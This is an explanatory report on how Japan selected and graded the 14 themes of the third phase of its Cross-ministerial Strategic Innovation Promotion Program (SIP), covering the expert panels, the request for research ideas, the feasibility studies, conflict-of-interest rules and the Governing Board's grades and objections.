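# How Japan chose the 14 themes of the third phase of its Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)

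## What SIP is and what its first two phases had shown

The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program, or SIP, is a Japanese research programme that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) has run since fiscal 2014. The Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and coordinates the ministries. SIP pays for a small number of missions, called themes, in fields where one ministry would struggle to do the work alone, such as self-driving cars, disaster response and deep-sea minerals. Each theme contains many research topics and is meant to take its results from basic research into everyday use. The programme runs in five-year phases. The third began in April 2023 and ends in March 2028.

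SIP goes back to two cabinet decisions of June 2013. Each ministry had been funding its own research, and according to the Cabinet Office's general policy evaluation, *総合評価書* (2019), these projects overlapped and were weakly linked. The government therefore put money for joint research into the Cabinet Office's own budget. The sum equalled about 4 percent of state spending on promoting science and technology.

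### Who decides

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) heads SIP. The prime minister chairs it, and its 14 members include the chief cabinet secretary, several ministers, and experts from universities and industry. The OECD, in *The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* (2020), counted SIP among the very few programmes in the world that a high-level advisory council both manages and funds. CSTI formally sets the themes, their leaders and their budgets every year, but in practice its expert members make these decisions as the Governing Board. According to the Cabinet Office's final evaluation of the first phase, *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（ＳＩＰ）第１期 制度評価 最終報告* (2019), the board also decides the research plans, allocates the money and evaluates the results.

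One outside expert, the Program Director (PD), leads each theme. The Cabinet Office recruits PDs by open call and keeps the post separate from the research, so that PDs don't have to judge their own projects. In the first phase, they came from universities and from companies such as Toyota, Mitsubishi Electric and Tokyo Gas. The PD chairs a committee that includes the ministries concerned, some of which control the regulations that a new technology has to satisfy. The PD does not hold the money, which passes from the Cabinet Office through a supervising ministry to a research promotion agency, such as the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) or the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). The agency signs the contracts with researchers.

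SIP's founders took the idea of the PD partly from DARPA, the American defence research agency. The OECD credited PDs with strong leadership and wide powers, but the Cabinet Office's reviewers, who interviewed or surveyed about 80 people in and around the first phase, reported that PDs held part-time posts with too little support and that some did little more than mediate between interested parties. They also reported that PDs' instructions sometimes clashed with the rules of the agency that held the researchers' contracts.

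### The first two phases

The figures below come from NCGM's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）「統合型ヘルスケアシステムの構築」公募説明会* (2023), the slides from a briefing where a Cabinet Office official introduced the programme to applicants. NCGM, a national medical research centre, is the promotion agency for the healthcare theme.

| Phase | Fiscal years | Themes | Budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014–2018 | 11 | 32.5 billion yen for four years, then 28 billion |
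| Second | 2018–2022 | 12 | 32.5 billion yen in the first year, then 28 billion |
| Third | 2023–2027 | 14 | 28 billion yen in fiscal 2023 |

The second phase started a year early because industry wanted no gap between phases, so the two overlapped in fiscal 2018. The number of themes has grown while the budget has shrunk, so the average annual budget per theme fell from about 3 billion yen when the first phase was at full size to about 2 billion at the start of the third.

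Outside experts reviewed the 11 themes of the first phase about three years after it ended. They reported progress towards practical use in every theme in the Cabinet Office's follow-up evaluation, *SIP第１期追跡評価について* (2023). The self-driving theme had led to a company that makes high-precision road maps. Honda used the maps in the car it launched in 2021, the first in the world to reach Level 3, at which a car drives itself under set conditions. Work on ammonia as a fuel had reached large-scale trials in power-station boilers. The design and manufacturing theme had produced less, mainly trained people and useful contacts, and the experts attributed this in part to topics that ended midway.

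The Cabinet Office organised these evaluations of its own programme, and six of the eight experts in the follow-up had also sat on the group that reviewed the second phase in 2021. Because the evaluators were likely to favour the programme, their criticisms probably deserve more weight than their praise.

### The call for a third phase

The Sixth Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which the government adopted in March 2021, set the timetable for choosing new themes. The Cabinet Office's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）第2期 制度中間評価ワーキンググループ（WG）（第2回） 議事要旨* (2021), the minutes of a meeting of the group reviewing the second phase, records how an official described the draft plan a month before its adoption. CSTI would first identify the social problems that Japan had to tackle over the medium to long term, among them infectious disease, ageing and disasters, and then look within them for technical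 work that crossed ministries. It would work towards a list of candidates by the end of 2021, and the third phase would start in fiscal 2023.

The plan's picture of the future is called Society 5.0, a society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems. The Cabinet Office's *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（次期SIP）の課題設定に向けて* (25 November 2021), the framework paper for the third phase, proposed deriving themes from this picture by backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working back to what must be done now. Its chart had Society 5.0 at the top, fields of use such as health, food, mobility, energy and learning beneath it, and the foundation technologies at the bottom: quantum technology, materials, biotechnology, and a group for AI, data, connected devices and security.

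The two lower layers did not have equal standing. Developing a foundation technology could not be an end in itself, so one could become a theme only if its supporters tied it to a field of use and to concrete applications. Takashi Mizuochi of Mitsubishi Electric had made a similar request to the review group, saying that the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, a business association, wanted SIP to start from social problems and industrial competitiveness rather than from keywords like "AI" or "quantum".

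### Five faults

The Cabinet Office also listed SIP's problems so far in the framework paper. Five years was too short to finish everything. Trials often led no further because SIP had no adequate way of putting their results into use. It was unclear how far a theme should get by the end of its phase. Matching funds, which SIP asks companies to contribute, encouraged short-sighted work. The programme had also drawn in too few new ideas from universities and start-ups.

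The first three faults are closely related, and the 2019 evaluation contains much of the evidence for them. PDs and ministries disagreed about what counted as the end point, and the definition varied from theme to theme. The reviewers wrote that five years was clearly not enough if SIP was supposed to take basic research almost to the product stage. They preferred to see SIP as fitting seven or eight years of work into five. But in information technology and security, five years was rather long, since the field could move on before a project ended.

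The Cabinet Office responded by separating what a theme should achieve by the end of SIP from what should follow about five years later. It marked the boundary with two nine-level scales. Technology readiness levels (TRL), which come from NASA, run from the discovery of a basic principle at 1 to mass production at 9. At TRL 7, leading users test the whole system. Business readiness levels (BRL), which the paper takes from a 2019 work by Richie Ramsden and Mohaimin Chowdhury, run from a first business idea to an established place in the market. At BRL 7, customers give regular feedback and the team has a plan for improving the product. SIP's task would end at about level 7 on both scales, where the costs look workable and a company's business division can take over.

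The paper illustrates this with a self-driving service. Researchers first run a vehicle on the grounds of their institute and propose a service model. By the end of SIP, residents of one town can pay to ride in an experimental driverless vehicle. The final outcome is a commercial service with production vehicles in several places across the country. The Cabinet Office looked to new rules, public purchasing, investment funds and international standards for that last step. The longer timetable seems realistic, since the ammonia research from the first phase was still in trials three years after its funding ended.

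The second scale addresses an objection Mizuochi had raised in the review group, that society may not use a technology even if it reaches TRL 9. The Cabinet Office later added scales for regulation, social acceptance and the supply of trained people, as NCGM's slides show.

The framework also has a more practical remedy for trials, which is to hold them where the problem is acute, local people cooperate, somebody will keep the service going afterwards, and other regions can copy it.

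The fourth fault came from an earlier remedy. In 2019 the reviewers proposed that companies pay half the cost of topics close to the market, from the third-year evaluation onwards, to show that they were serious, but warned that this could fill SIP with short-term work. The Governing Board adopted the rule that year. For the Cabinet Office's *SIP第2期 制度中間評価報告* (2021), the interim evaluation of the second phase, 232 of 327 people involved in the programme answered a survey. Most features of SIP won the approval of 70 percent or more, but the half-and-half rule got about 46 percent, with 32 percent against.

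Several respondents feared that the matching-fund rule had made the research more timid. When Mizuochi asked whether anyone had compared projects with and without matching funds, the official at the meeting knew of no such study. The official also said that the themes ranked third and fourth the year before had attracted very little company money. The reviewers concluded that it was too early to judge the rule, and the framework paper contains no new version of it. The Cabinet Office instead proposed widening the "cooperative domain", the work that rival companies can share before they compete, such as common maps or safety tests.

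Its answer on start-ups was less detailed. Officials distinguished start-ups that bring a technology to SIP, those that spin out of a participating university and those that build a business on SIP's databases. They said each kind needed its own form of involvement but left the specifics for later.

### Topics dropped, cut and added

In the framework paper, the Cabinet Office set out three complaints from researchers: topics ended before they could show results, teams could not stay together after a poor grade led to a budget cut, and new topics were introduced without proper study.

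All three have some support in the record. In the first phase, some themes ran more than 50 topics at once, and the reviewers found many that had started with a technology and then looked for a need it could meet. Most of these ended during the yearly evaluations. In the second phase, according to the minutes, the energy theme lost 50 percent of its budget after a weak first year, and the theme on big data and AI lost 30 percent. PDs also had very little time to plan. The Cabinet Office appointed most of them on 12 April 2018, and their draft plans went to the Governing Board on 14 June. Only about 46 percent of respondents to the 2021 survey thought the planning period was adequate.

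The complaint about budget cuts is the hardest to assess. Dissatisfaction with the board and how it divided the money was highest in themes with low grades, so the reviewers of the second phase set the matter aside. One of them recalled that the energy theme had begun as a collection of separate projects and gained an overall picture only after a harsh assessment. The follow-up evaluation likewise attributed the largest successes of the first phase to PDs who had narrowed their themes in response to evaluations. Cutting themes back had therefore done some good, although the design and manufacturing theme had lost some of its results that way.

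The framework is meant to keep the pressure while making it more predictable. A feasibility study comes first, in a "year zero" before the five years begin. This went well beyond the advice of the second phase's reviewers, who had asked for at least three months of planning. Topics that pass the study normally continue until the interim evaluation in the third year. Each keeps a basic level of funding, and the yearly grades change only the amount above that. The interim evaluation includes a stage gate, at which topics that cannot be justified are stopped. Any topic that joins later also needs a feasibility study.

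The 2019 reviewers noted that no whole theme had ever been stopped midway, however poor its grades, because SIP had no clear mechanism for ending one. They suggested a stage gate at about the third year. The Cabinet Office adopted a gate for individual topics and allowed them to move between themes, but the framework has no procedure for closing a whole theme, so a poor choice at the start would be difficult to undo.

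Ken Okazaki, an engineer who had helped to grade the themes, told the review group in February 2021 that the forces behind their selection were largely hidden, and asked what part the ministries played. An official replied that ministries, companies and others were already proposing ideas for the third phase, and that nobody had yet decided how to examine them. By November, the framework paper had set out the order of steps. Candidate themes would come first, followed by an open call for research ideas, the appointment of provisional PDs, and feasibility studies under their direction. Within weeks, the government named 15 candidate themes.

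## How candidate themes were picked and studied, 2021 to 2022

The Cabinet Office gathered evidence for the third phase in three rounds. In the autumn of 2021, a panel of experts discussed target areas, and on 23 December the Governing Board chose 15 candidate themes. The other two rounds supplied research topics for these candidates. Researchers and companies sent in ideas in early 2022, and a task force for each candidate then studied what was feasible.

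### The panel on target areas

The Cabinet Office proposed the panel in September 2021. The panel's task was to find areas that could help achieve Society 5.0 by around 2030, with 2050 in view. Each area had to require joint work by ministries, companies and universities, and new standards, rules or business models as well as technology.

The Cabinet Office's membership list has 12 people. Four were from business bodies: Keidanren (the largest business federation), the Japan Association of Corporate Executives, the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon. Osaka University and the University of Tokyo had one member each. The other six were the head of NEDO's technology strategy centre, the deputy head of JST's policy centre, a researcher from the science ministry's policy institute who also worked at the Cabinet Office, two expert members of CSTI,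 and the official adviser who supervises all of SIP.

The panel's members knew the programme well, but few were independent of it. The two CSTI members also sat on the Governing Board, which would receive the panel's report, and NEDO and JST went on to manage six of the 15 feasibility studies. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the panel's last meeting, *次期ＳＩＰターゲット領域有識者検討会議（第 4 回）（概要）* (2022), list one of the CSTI members, Kazuhito Hashimoto, as president of the National Institute for Materials Science, which managed the study on materials. Nobody on the panel represented patients, schools or local governments.

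The Cabinet Office also invited proposals from its own divisions, other ministries, the agencies that manage SIP's contracts, and industry. Officials combined these with the backcasting exercise in a draft for the panel's second meeting, on 17 November. The draft started from two goals in the Basic Plan, a safe and resilient society and one where each person can achieve well-being, and divided them into ten pictures of the future, such as a carbon-neutral society or one where people stay healthy for longer. For each picture, it listed problems from the plan and from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and a target area. Five more areas came from technologies and systems that would serve many fields: AI and data, quantum technology, materials, robots that work alongside people, and the virtual economy.

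The draft's list of proposals gives some idea of how much the backcasting mattered. Disaster response had ten proposals, on subjects from volcanic ash to heatstroke forecasts. The ocean area had two, on deep-sea rare earths and on carbon dioxide, and SIP was already funding deep-sea exploration. Learning and work had only one, about industrial technology for a circular economy, and none of the three listed for robotics and the virtual economy was about robots. Officials had probably derived these areas from the picture of the future, but the ocean area could just as easily have come from existing work. The draft gives the proposals' titles but not who sent them, so it only partly answers Okazaki's question about the influence of ministries.

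All 15 areas in the November draft stayed in the Cabinet Office's version of 15 December, which became the panel's interim report, but some changed in name or scope. An "inclusive wellness system" of healthy food and wearable devices became an "inclusive community platform", meant to help people take part in society whatever their sex, age or disability. "Quality of life and work" became learning and work after the pandemic. Officials extended the food area to consider older people and the AI area to include a platform for linking data. They also added examples of the technologies, shared systems and rules that each area might need. The link to the UN goals remained rather loose, and both versions gave climate action the number of the goal for life on land.

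According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the December meeting, members liked the overall plan. One objected that SIP could not build a whole food chain and should aim to supply the missing parts. Another warned that AI and data platforms changed so much from year to year that the programme would have to keep adjusting. Members worried more about carrying out the plan. They doubted that enough capable directors would come forward, and that ministries, which find it easiest to work alone, would really cooperate.

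The minutes contain no comparison between the 15 areas and others that SIP might have chosen. Since no area joined or left the list after November, the panel seems to have refined a selection that officials had largely made. Its approval is evidence that well-informed people found the list sensible, but not that these were Japan's 15 most important problems.

The Governing Board accepted the list eight days later. It also named smart communities, cities and islands as a cross-cutting item, separate from the 15 candidates. According to the Cabinet Office's record of the decision, the problems to be addressed under AI and data and under quantum technology would be settled after the government had revised its national strategies. As a result, those two candidates entered the next round with less definite aims than candidates such as disaster response.

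In July 2026 the Cabinet Office returned to this method for the next phase of SIP, setting up a similar panel. Three meetings are planned from September to November, and candidates are due to be chosen in December.

### The call for research ideas

The request for information (RFI) opened in January 2022 and closed on 28 February. The Cabinet Office asked for research ideas within the 15 candidate themes, but did not ask whether those were the right themes. On the form in its call, *「戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）研究開発テーマに関する情報提供依頼（RFI；Request for Information）」の公募* (2022), respondents ticked one candidate as the main area and up to three as related areas. They described the work in no more than 500 Japanese characters and could add their partners, papers and patents.

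The call was open to organisations that might carry out the research and to people who worked for them. Respondents did not need their employer's permission and were not promised funding. The leaders of the feasibility studies could ignore submitted ideas or take up ones that nobody had submitted, and the researchers would later be chosen through a separate open call.

The Cabinet Office had explained the change by comparing SIP to its own canteen. In earlier phases, it had bought ingredients from ministries and industry, fixed a set menu, and then hired a chef who could only adjust the seasoning. This time, market research would determine the kind of food, many producers would offer ingredients through the RFI, the chef would decide what to cook, and diners would judge the meal.

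The Cabinet Office received 971 ideas. The breakdown comes from the Cabinet Office's *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）のPD候補の選定について* (2022).

| Candidate theme | Universities | National research institutes | Companies | Industry and professional bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure management | 103 | 41 | 57 | 16 | 217 |
| Disaster response | 56 | 59 | 71 | 5 | 191 |
| Healthcare | 45 | 7 | 30 | 16 | 98 |
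| Ocean security | 11 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| Circular economy | 29 | 12 | 31 | 5 | 77 |
| Food chain | 36 | 18 | 12 | 2 | 68 |
| Energy management | 35 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 67 |
| Mobility | 13 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 43 |
| Quantum technology | 9 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| Materials | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| AI and data | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Robotics | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Inclusive community | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
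| Learning and work | 6 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Virtual economy | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| **All** | **384** | **235** | **292** | **60** | **971** |

Infrastructure and disaster response together drew 42 percent of the ideas. Japan's ageing bridges and frequent earthquakes probably explain part of this. But the number of ideas also depends on how many people work in a field, how well they know SIP, and how many forms each organisation sends in. National research institutes supplied 54 of the 80 ideas on the ocean and companies only 10, which suggests the field has a few large public institutes. Infrastructure had 18 times as many ideas as the virtual economy, but this doesn't mean it was 18 times as important.

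The panel discussed the figures at its last meeting, on 22 March 2022. Members thought that candidates such as infrastructure and healthcare had attracted many ideas because people in those fields faced pressing problems. They attributed the low figures for quantum technology, AI and materials to the small number of organisations working on them. According to one comment in the Cabinet Office's minutes, candidates with many ideas were likely to succeed. That seems doubtful, since a crowded field can produce a long list of small, unconnected projects, a common weakness of SIP's first phase.

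Only 38 of the ideas submitted to the call, about 4 percent, came from firms less than ten years old. Quantum technology was an exception, as young firms submitted four of its seven company ideas.

Officials then sorted the ideas into draft sub-themes, which they set out in the Cabinet Office's *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の各課題候補に係る情報提供依頼（RFI）結果の整理について* (2022). The infrastructure ideas formed two large groups, with 75 on making existing structures last longer and 74 on new building methods. The 21 ideas on AI and data were much more varied. Six dealt with reliable data platforms, five with uses of AI in areas such as retail, three with making semiconductors, two with chips and power devices, two with security checks on software and hardware, and one with the ethical and legal side of AI.

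The last two were about federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without bringing the data together, and secure computation, which analyses data while keeping it hidden from those who process it. Only two of the 21 ideas covered these methods, but the Cabinet Office made them central to the skills it wanted in the leader of the AI study. Panel members had noticed that secure computation also came up under other candidates, and suggested developing it once, under AI and data, for all of them to use. This made it look more like a tool for other themes than a mission of its own, which mattered when the board graded the candidates.

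The Cabinet Office had also planned to use e-CSTI, a government system for analysing research data. It would place each respondent's papers on a map of scientific fields, compare them with the most-cited tenth of papers, and trace who cited whom. Members who saw a trial analysis in March thought it useful for a broad view but said individual ideas needed separate assessment. A promising idea might have no papers behind it, and a long list of papers might only reflect how much a field published. The form had also made papers optional, which left gaps in the data.

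### Leaders with interests in the field

In earlier phases, program directors (PDs) had taken over themes that others had put together. In a March 2022 paper, the Cabinet Office asked whether PDs should be involved from the stage of collecting topics. It advertised for PD candidates from 1 to 22 April, too late for them to help run the request for information (RFI) but in time for them to choose among the results. It wanted people who could set out a vision for a whole theme, knew the technology, markets and regulations, and in principle had at least five years' experience of managing large projects.

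The Governing Board chose one person for each candidate theme on 26 May. Nine worked mainly at universities, five held company posts, and one came from a national research institute. Shoichi Ishii, chosen for the ocean study, was already program director of the second phase's deep-sea theme. For AI and data, the board chose Yasuyuki Miyamoto, a professor of electrical and electronic engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The Cabinet Office planned to add specialists in secure computation and AI security to that task force. It also planned to look for women and younger people as possible deputies in all 15 studies.

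Yoshiyuki Sankai, who led the robotics study, was a professor at the University of Tsukuba and chief executive of Cyberdyne, a robotics company. A plan for robotics research could easily affect his company's interests. The same problem was likely to arise across SIP, because the people who know a field best often work for organisations that expect to take part in the research.

Under SIP's old rule, the Governing Board had to receive a report justifying any funding that might reach a PD's own organisation, directly or indirectly. According to the Cabinet Office's conflict-of-interest policy, which the board adopted on the day it chose the PD candidates, the extra work and delay had made such funding almost impossible and had hindered the research. In March, the expert panel had heard a call to relax the conditions as far as possible.

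Under the new policy, a conflict of interest was acceptable unless someone put their employer's interests ahead of SIP's. If a PD candidate's organisation might win the contract to run a study, the candidate could not contact prospective applicants about it while the call was open, or take part in the selection. If the organisation might be paid to investigate a research topic, the candidate could not vote on that topic or on the terms of the contract, but could still join the discussion before the vote.

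If doubts remained, for example because most of the money would go to the candidate's employer, the candidate had to declare this to the Cabinet Office before the decision. The Cabinet Office would then consult an outside committee. According to the Cabinet Office's *次期 SIPの FSに係る第三者委員会の設置について* (2022), the committee consisted of an accountant, a lawyer and an academic, who met in private and could propose remedies.

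These rules probably helped SIP to recruit people with current industrial experience. They were weakest in the discussion before the vote, where a leader could steer a plan towards work that suited a particular organisation. They also relied on candidates to judge when their own position might look suspicious.

### The feasibility studies

Each PD candidate chaired a task force of ministries, outside experts and the agency that managed the study. The task force had to describe the problem, compare Japan's position with that of other countries, pick the research topics worth pursuing, and draft a five-year plan. When members could not agree, the chair decided after consulting the Cabinet Office. Under the Cabinet Office's founding rules, meetings were closed unless the chair opened them.

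The agency hired a survey contractor for the general research, and either the agency or the contractor paid research institutes to examine particular topics. The institutes might build a prototype, run a simulation or interview future users. The Cabinet Office's *次期 SIP のフィージビリティスタディ（FS）の運営方針* (2022), the operating policy for the studies, gave each candidate theme 100 million yen and allowed up to 100 million more if the PD candidate requested it and the Governing Board agreed. The allocations in the Cabinet Office's task force plan total 2.9 billion yen.

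| Managing agency | Candidate themes studied | Budget (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| NEDO | Mobility (200), AI and data (200), robotics (175), virtual economy (175) | 750 |
| JST | Energy management (200), learning and work (175) | 375 |
| National Institutes of Biomedical Innovation, Health and Nutrition | Healthcare (200), inclusive community (175) | 375 |
| Bio-oriented Technology Research Advancement Institution | Food chain | 200 |
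| Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology | Ocean security | 200 |
| Environmental Restoration and Conservation Agency | Circular economy | 200 |
| National Research Institute for Earth Science and Disaster Resilience (NIED) | Disaster response | 200 |
| Public Works Research Institute | Infrastructure management | 200 |
| National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology | Quantum technology | 200 |
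| National Institute for Materials Science | Materials | 200 |

Eleven candidate themes received the maximum and four received 175 million yen. Those four had the fewest ideas in the RFI, 17 or fewer each, while AI and data, with 21, received the maximum. The board may have used the RFI to judge how much there was to study, or the PD candidates may have asked for less. The difference was small, and infrastructure received no more than AI and data despite having ten times as many ideas.

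The studies had less than the full year that the phrase "year zero" suggests. The operating policy scheduled them to start after PD candidates were chosen in May and to report by the end of December. The virtual economy task force began on 20 June, according to the Cabinet Office, but others started later. The disaster research institute NIED advertised for its survey contractor in June, planned to choose one in early August, and expected work to start in the middle of that month (防災科研, 2022). The board began grading the draft plans in mid-December, so this left about four months, twice as long as PDs had in the second phase.

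The studies could show whether a candidate had workable topics and a plausible route to practical use. They were poorly suited to showing which candidates most deserved money, because each task force looked only at its own field. The people involved also had reasons to be optimistic, since the PD candidates could apply for the permanent posts in early 2023 and the institutes that examined a topic might later bid to research it.

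### From 16 ideas to a plan for learning and work

The candidate theme on learning and work, one of the two that JST studied, went beyond the ideas people had sent in. The Cabinet Office sorted the 16 ideas for it into four groups: eight on new ways to learn and work, including virtual classrooms and offices; four on new methods of assessment; three on platforms for education and work; and one on the harms of going online, such as sickness from virtual reality. Officials then drew up a structure that also included local communities and new jobs in the regions. No ideas had been counted under these parts, but they matched existing government programmes.

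In March the expert panel was told that the candidate theme should emphasise learning, because CSTI was already linking education to regional revival. The Governing Board gave the same instruction. When Norihiro Nishimura, a professor and vice-president at Mie University, set up the task force on 1 August, the Cabinet Office's founding paper repeated the instruction and tied the work to the government's policy package on education.

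By January 2023, the draft plan had five sub-themes (Cabinet Office, *次期SIP（SIP第３期）の課題の決定について*, 2023). Researchers would design a new kind of learning, connect it with work, create virtual spaces for both, test the results in selected regions, and develop the social foundations to support it. Virtual spaces and assessment both came from the RFI, while the emphasis on learning and the regions came more from the panel, the board and existing policy. It is harder to tell why the task force dropped or combined particular ideas, because it met in private by default.

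The Cabinet Office finished the plan on 16 March 2023, and Nishimura became the permanent PD. JST sought leaders for 17 research topics under the application rules in *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）2023 年度公募要領* (2023). It received 36 applications and chose 13 leaders (*第 3期課題「ポストコロナ時代の学び方・働き方を実現するプラットフォームの構築」における研究開発責任者の決定について*, 2023). More than twice as many applicants applied as had sent ideas to the RFI, perhaps because this call offered funding.

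## How the Governing Board graded 15 candidates and settled on 14 themes

From 15 to 23 December 2022, the 15 PD candidates discussed the results of their feasibility studies with the Governing Board. At least three board members took part in each discussion and then graded the candidate theme on a standard form. The board's published evaluation, the Cabinet Office's *次期SIP（SIP第3期）課題候補に係る事前評価* (2023), gives the rest of the timetable. On 27 December, officials told the PD candidates whether their themes were likely to go ahead and how much money they could expect, and asked them to address the board's concerns. Some needed a second hearing, on 12 or 13 January, but the board did not publish which ones. On 26 January 2023, the board settled on 14 themes and adopted a draft plan for each.

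The full council, CSTI, played a small part. It revised the basic policy for SIP by written procedure in December 2022 and, according to the Cabinet Office, heard a report on the 14 themes on 8 February 2023, almost two weeks after the Governing Board had chosen them. The board handled the rest of the process. It also revised its own operating guidelines on 23 December, the last day of the first hearings, so the PD candidates presented while the rules for the new phase were still changing.

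### Requirements, criteria and scales

A candidate theme had to meet nine requirements:

1. It aims to bring about Society 5.0.
2. It matters for solving social problems or for Japan's economy and industrial competitiveness.
3. It covers the whole route from basic research to practical use.
4. It needs several ministries to work together, and does not duplicate projects they already fund.
5. It has a strategy for business, regulation, public acceptance and skilled staff as well as for technology.
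6. It has a stage gate in the second or third year and a plan for who will carry on the work after SIP.
7. It sets out how it will use patents, international standards, data and regulatory reform.
8. Companies contribute, for example through matching funds, and have a way of turning the results into products.
9. It actively involves start-ups.

The form also had more detailed criteria, and those on the mission and its route to practical use counted most. Members had to judge how important the theme was, how clear its mission and targets were, and how well the task force had chosen its research topics. They were supposed to check that the task force had used the RFI and evidence such as market surveys and interviews to narrow down a range of topics, instead of choosing its topics in advance. The criteria on management included cooperation between ministries, the place of women and younger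 people in the team, and whether the state would pay for work that companies should do themselves.

Members gave one overall grade for the plan and another for the sum requested.

| Grade | Plan | Sum requested |
|---|---|---|
| S | Extremely good | Accept as requested |
| A | Good | Accept more or less as requested |
| B | Meets the requirements | Needs closer examination |
| C | Does not meet the requirements | Accept only part |
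| D | (not used) | Reject |

The form defined the grades for the requested sum more bluntly than the published scale did. On the form, a B meant about half the money, and a D meant that another programme should do the work.

None of the criteria required members to compare candidates with each other, although the board could merge or drop themes under the procedure. The board had said beforehand that all 15 candidates were important and that the review was not a *satei*, the word for an official assessment of a budget request. The review's stated purpose was to work out how to achieve the future envisioned for each theme, choose the topics that SIP should fund, and find other programmes for the rest.

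The board also used the results of the review to divide the budget. Officials explained this in a sentence they added to an extract from the evaluation, the Cabinet Office's *次期SIP（SIP第3期）課題候補に係る事前評価（ガバニングボード（令和５年１月２６日）資料１）のうち、予算関連箇所の抜粋* (2023), which the board received in March.

### The 14 themes and their grades

| Theme | Main work | Plan | Sum requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | Growing more soybeans, fertiliser and farmed fish at home | B | A |
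| Healthcare | Joining up hospital data to support treatment, research and policy | B | A |
| Inclusive community | Services that help people take part in local life | A | B |
| Learning and work | New ways of learning, tested in selected regions | B | B |
| Ocean security | Raising rare-earth mud from 6,000 metres; storing carbon dioxide | A | A |
| Energy management | Balancing renewable power, heat and hydrogen across sectors | A | A |
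| Circular economy | Tracking, sorting and reusing plastics | A | B |
| Disaster response | Rapid damage maps from satellites and sensors; flood control | A | A |
| Infrastructure management | Automated construction and data-based maintenance | B | A |
| Mobility | Shared transport data and safer streets | A | B |
| Robotics | Robots that support people in daily life | A | B |
| Virtual economy | Sharing touch and bodily sensation between real and virtual spaces | B | A |
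| Quantum technology | Test facilities and practical uses for quantum computing, security and sensing | A | A |
| Materials | Linking research data to help start-ups | A | B |

Nine plans received an A and five received a B. Eight budget requests received an A and six received a B. No plan or budget request received an S or a C.

The grades are too close together to rank the themes reliably, since all 14 plans were somewhere between adequate and good. As few as three members may have attended a hearing, so different people probably graded different themes, and one group might have given a B to a plan that another would have given an A. The board published only the final grades, which don't show whether its members disagreed.

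Themes with an A for their plan received an A for the sum requested less often than those with a B. Four of the nine themes with an A for their plan did so, compared with four of the five with a B. The plan grades also did not match the number of ideas each theme had attracted in the RFI. Infrastructure had attracted the most and received a B, while robotics and inclusive community had attracted few and each received an A.

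The materials theme was the only one of the 14 whose name changed. It began as a candidate on "process innovation" and its underlying technology, and became a theme on building an "ecosystem" for turning materials research into businesses. It aimed to produce start-ups that might become worth a billion dollars. The new name suited the theme's leader, Shosuke Kiba, a partner in the investment firm Universal Materials Incubator, and fitted the rule that a foundation technology could not be an end in itself.

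### The board's objections

The board's written comments are more informative than its grades. In four themes (circular economy, disaster response, infrastructure and mobility), it found that the sub-themes had only qualitative goals, and it asked for specific, measurable targets before any money was spent. Three of these four had an A for their plans, and disaster response also had an A for its budget, so an A evidently did not require measurable goals.

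Other themes had targets of the wrong kind. The energy management theme's proposed measure of progress was a roadmap for cutting an industry's carbon emissions by a percentage not yet specified. The board thought this was closer to a mission and asked for indicators of what SIP's work would directly achieve. The virtual economy theme's measure of success was the size of the market, which depends on much besides SIP, and the board also wanted measures such as productivity.

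The board's harshest comments were about the theme on learning and work. It found it hard to predict how far the planned outputs would lead to the desired results. It asked what was new about the "post-corona era" apart from going online, and how new ways of learning would lead to new ways of working. It also asked what "platform" meant in the theme's title, since the theme did not seem to be building a data platform. Although these basic questions were still open after the feasibility study, the board let the theme go ahead. It warned that the team overseeing SIP might want to discuss the answers before the money was spent.

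The objection to the ocean theme was a conflict of interest. The managing agency, the Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology, planned to lead some of the research itself, although managing agencies also award contracts and monitor progress. The Cabinet Office's December 2022 management arrangements allowed this if the research plan provided for it, after review by the board and public comment. The board accepted the arrangement in principle but, to keep it fair, asked the agency to explain in the plan why nobody else could do the work and to bring in outside experts.

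Two of the board's comments concerned the feasibility studies. It told the disaster response team to explain how the study had influenced its choice of topics, and it asked the infrastructure team to add comparisons with Europe and the United States so that readers could understand why it had chosen its topics. These two candidates had the most ideas from the RFI, so they had the most to narrow down. Their task forces may well have chosen carefully, but they had not yet explained to the board how they chose.

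Some of the advice was more basic. The board told the circular economy team to work out who its customers would be, and reminded it that a "minimum viable product" is a simple version meant for learning from customers. It told the inclusive community team to make sure that SIP did not end up supporting individual companies or tying users to one supplier. The board published a single comment on the healthcare plan, asking the team to keep to its timetable, but gave the plan only a B.

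The board wanted answers to most of these points before the themes' money was spent. The Cabinet Office followed up on them in hearings in July and August 2023, after the third phase had begun.

### What happened to AI and data

At the start of 2022, the candidate theme on AI and data had no settled aims, pending the revision of the national AI strategy. In March the board gave more guidance in the Cabinet Office's *各課題候補に係るPD候補の選定に当たって特に重視する視点* (2022). Under this guidance, the study was to centre on processing concealed data held in different places. It was also to look at defending AI data against cyberattacks and at compound semiconductors for AI image sensors.

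By August, the candidate's leader, Yasuyuki Miyamoto, had turned this into three main topics, which he presented to the board in *【AI・データの安全・安心な利活用のための基盤技術】検討タスクフォース進捗報告* (2022). The first was protecting privacy, mainly through secure computation. Several methods existed, but they were still separate components with problems of performance and public acceptance. Miyamoto wanted to make them work together.

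The second was the protection of AI systems. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, or make tiny changes to an input so that the model produces the wrong output. Other attacks copy a trained model or use its output to infer a user's private information.

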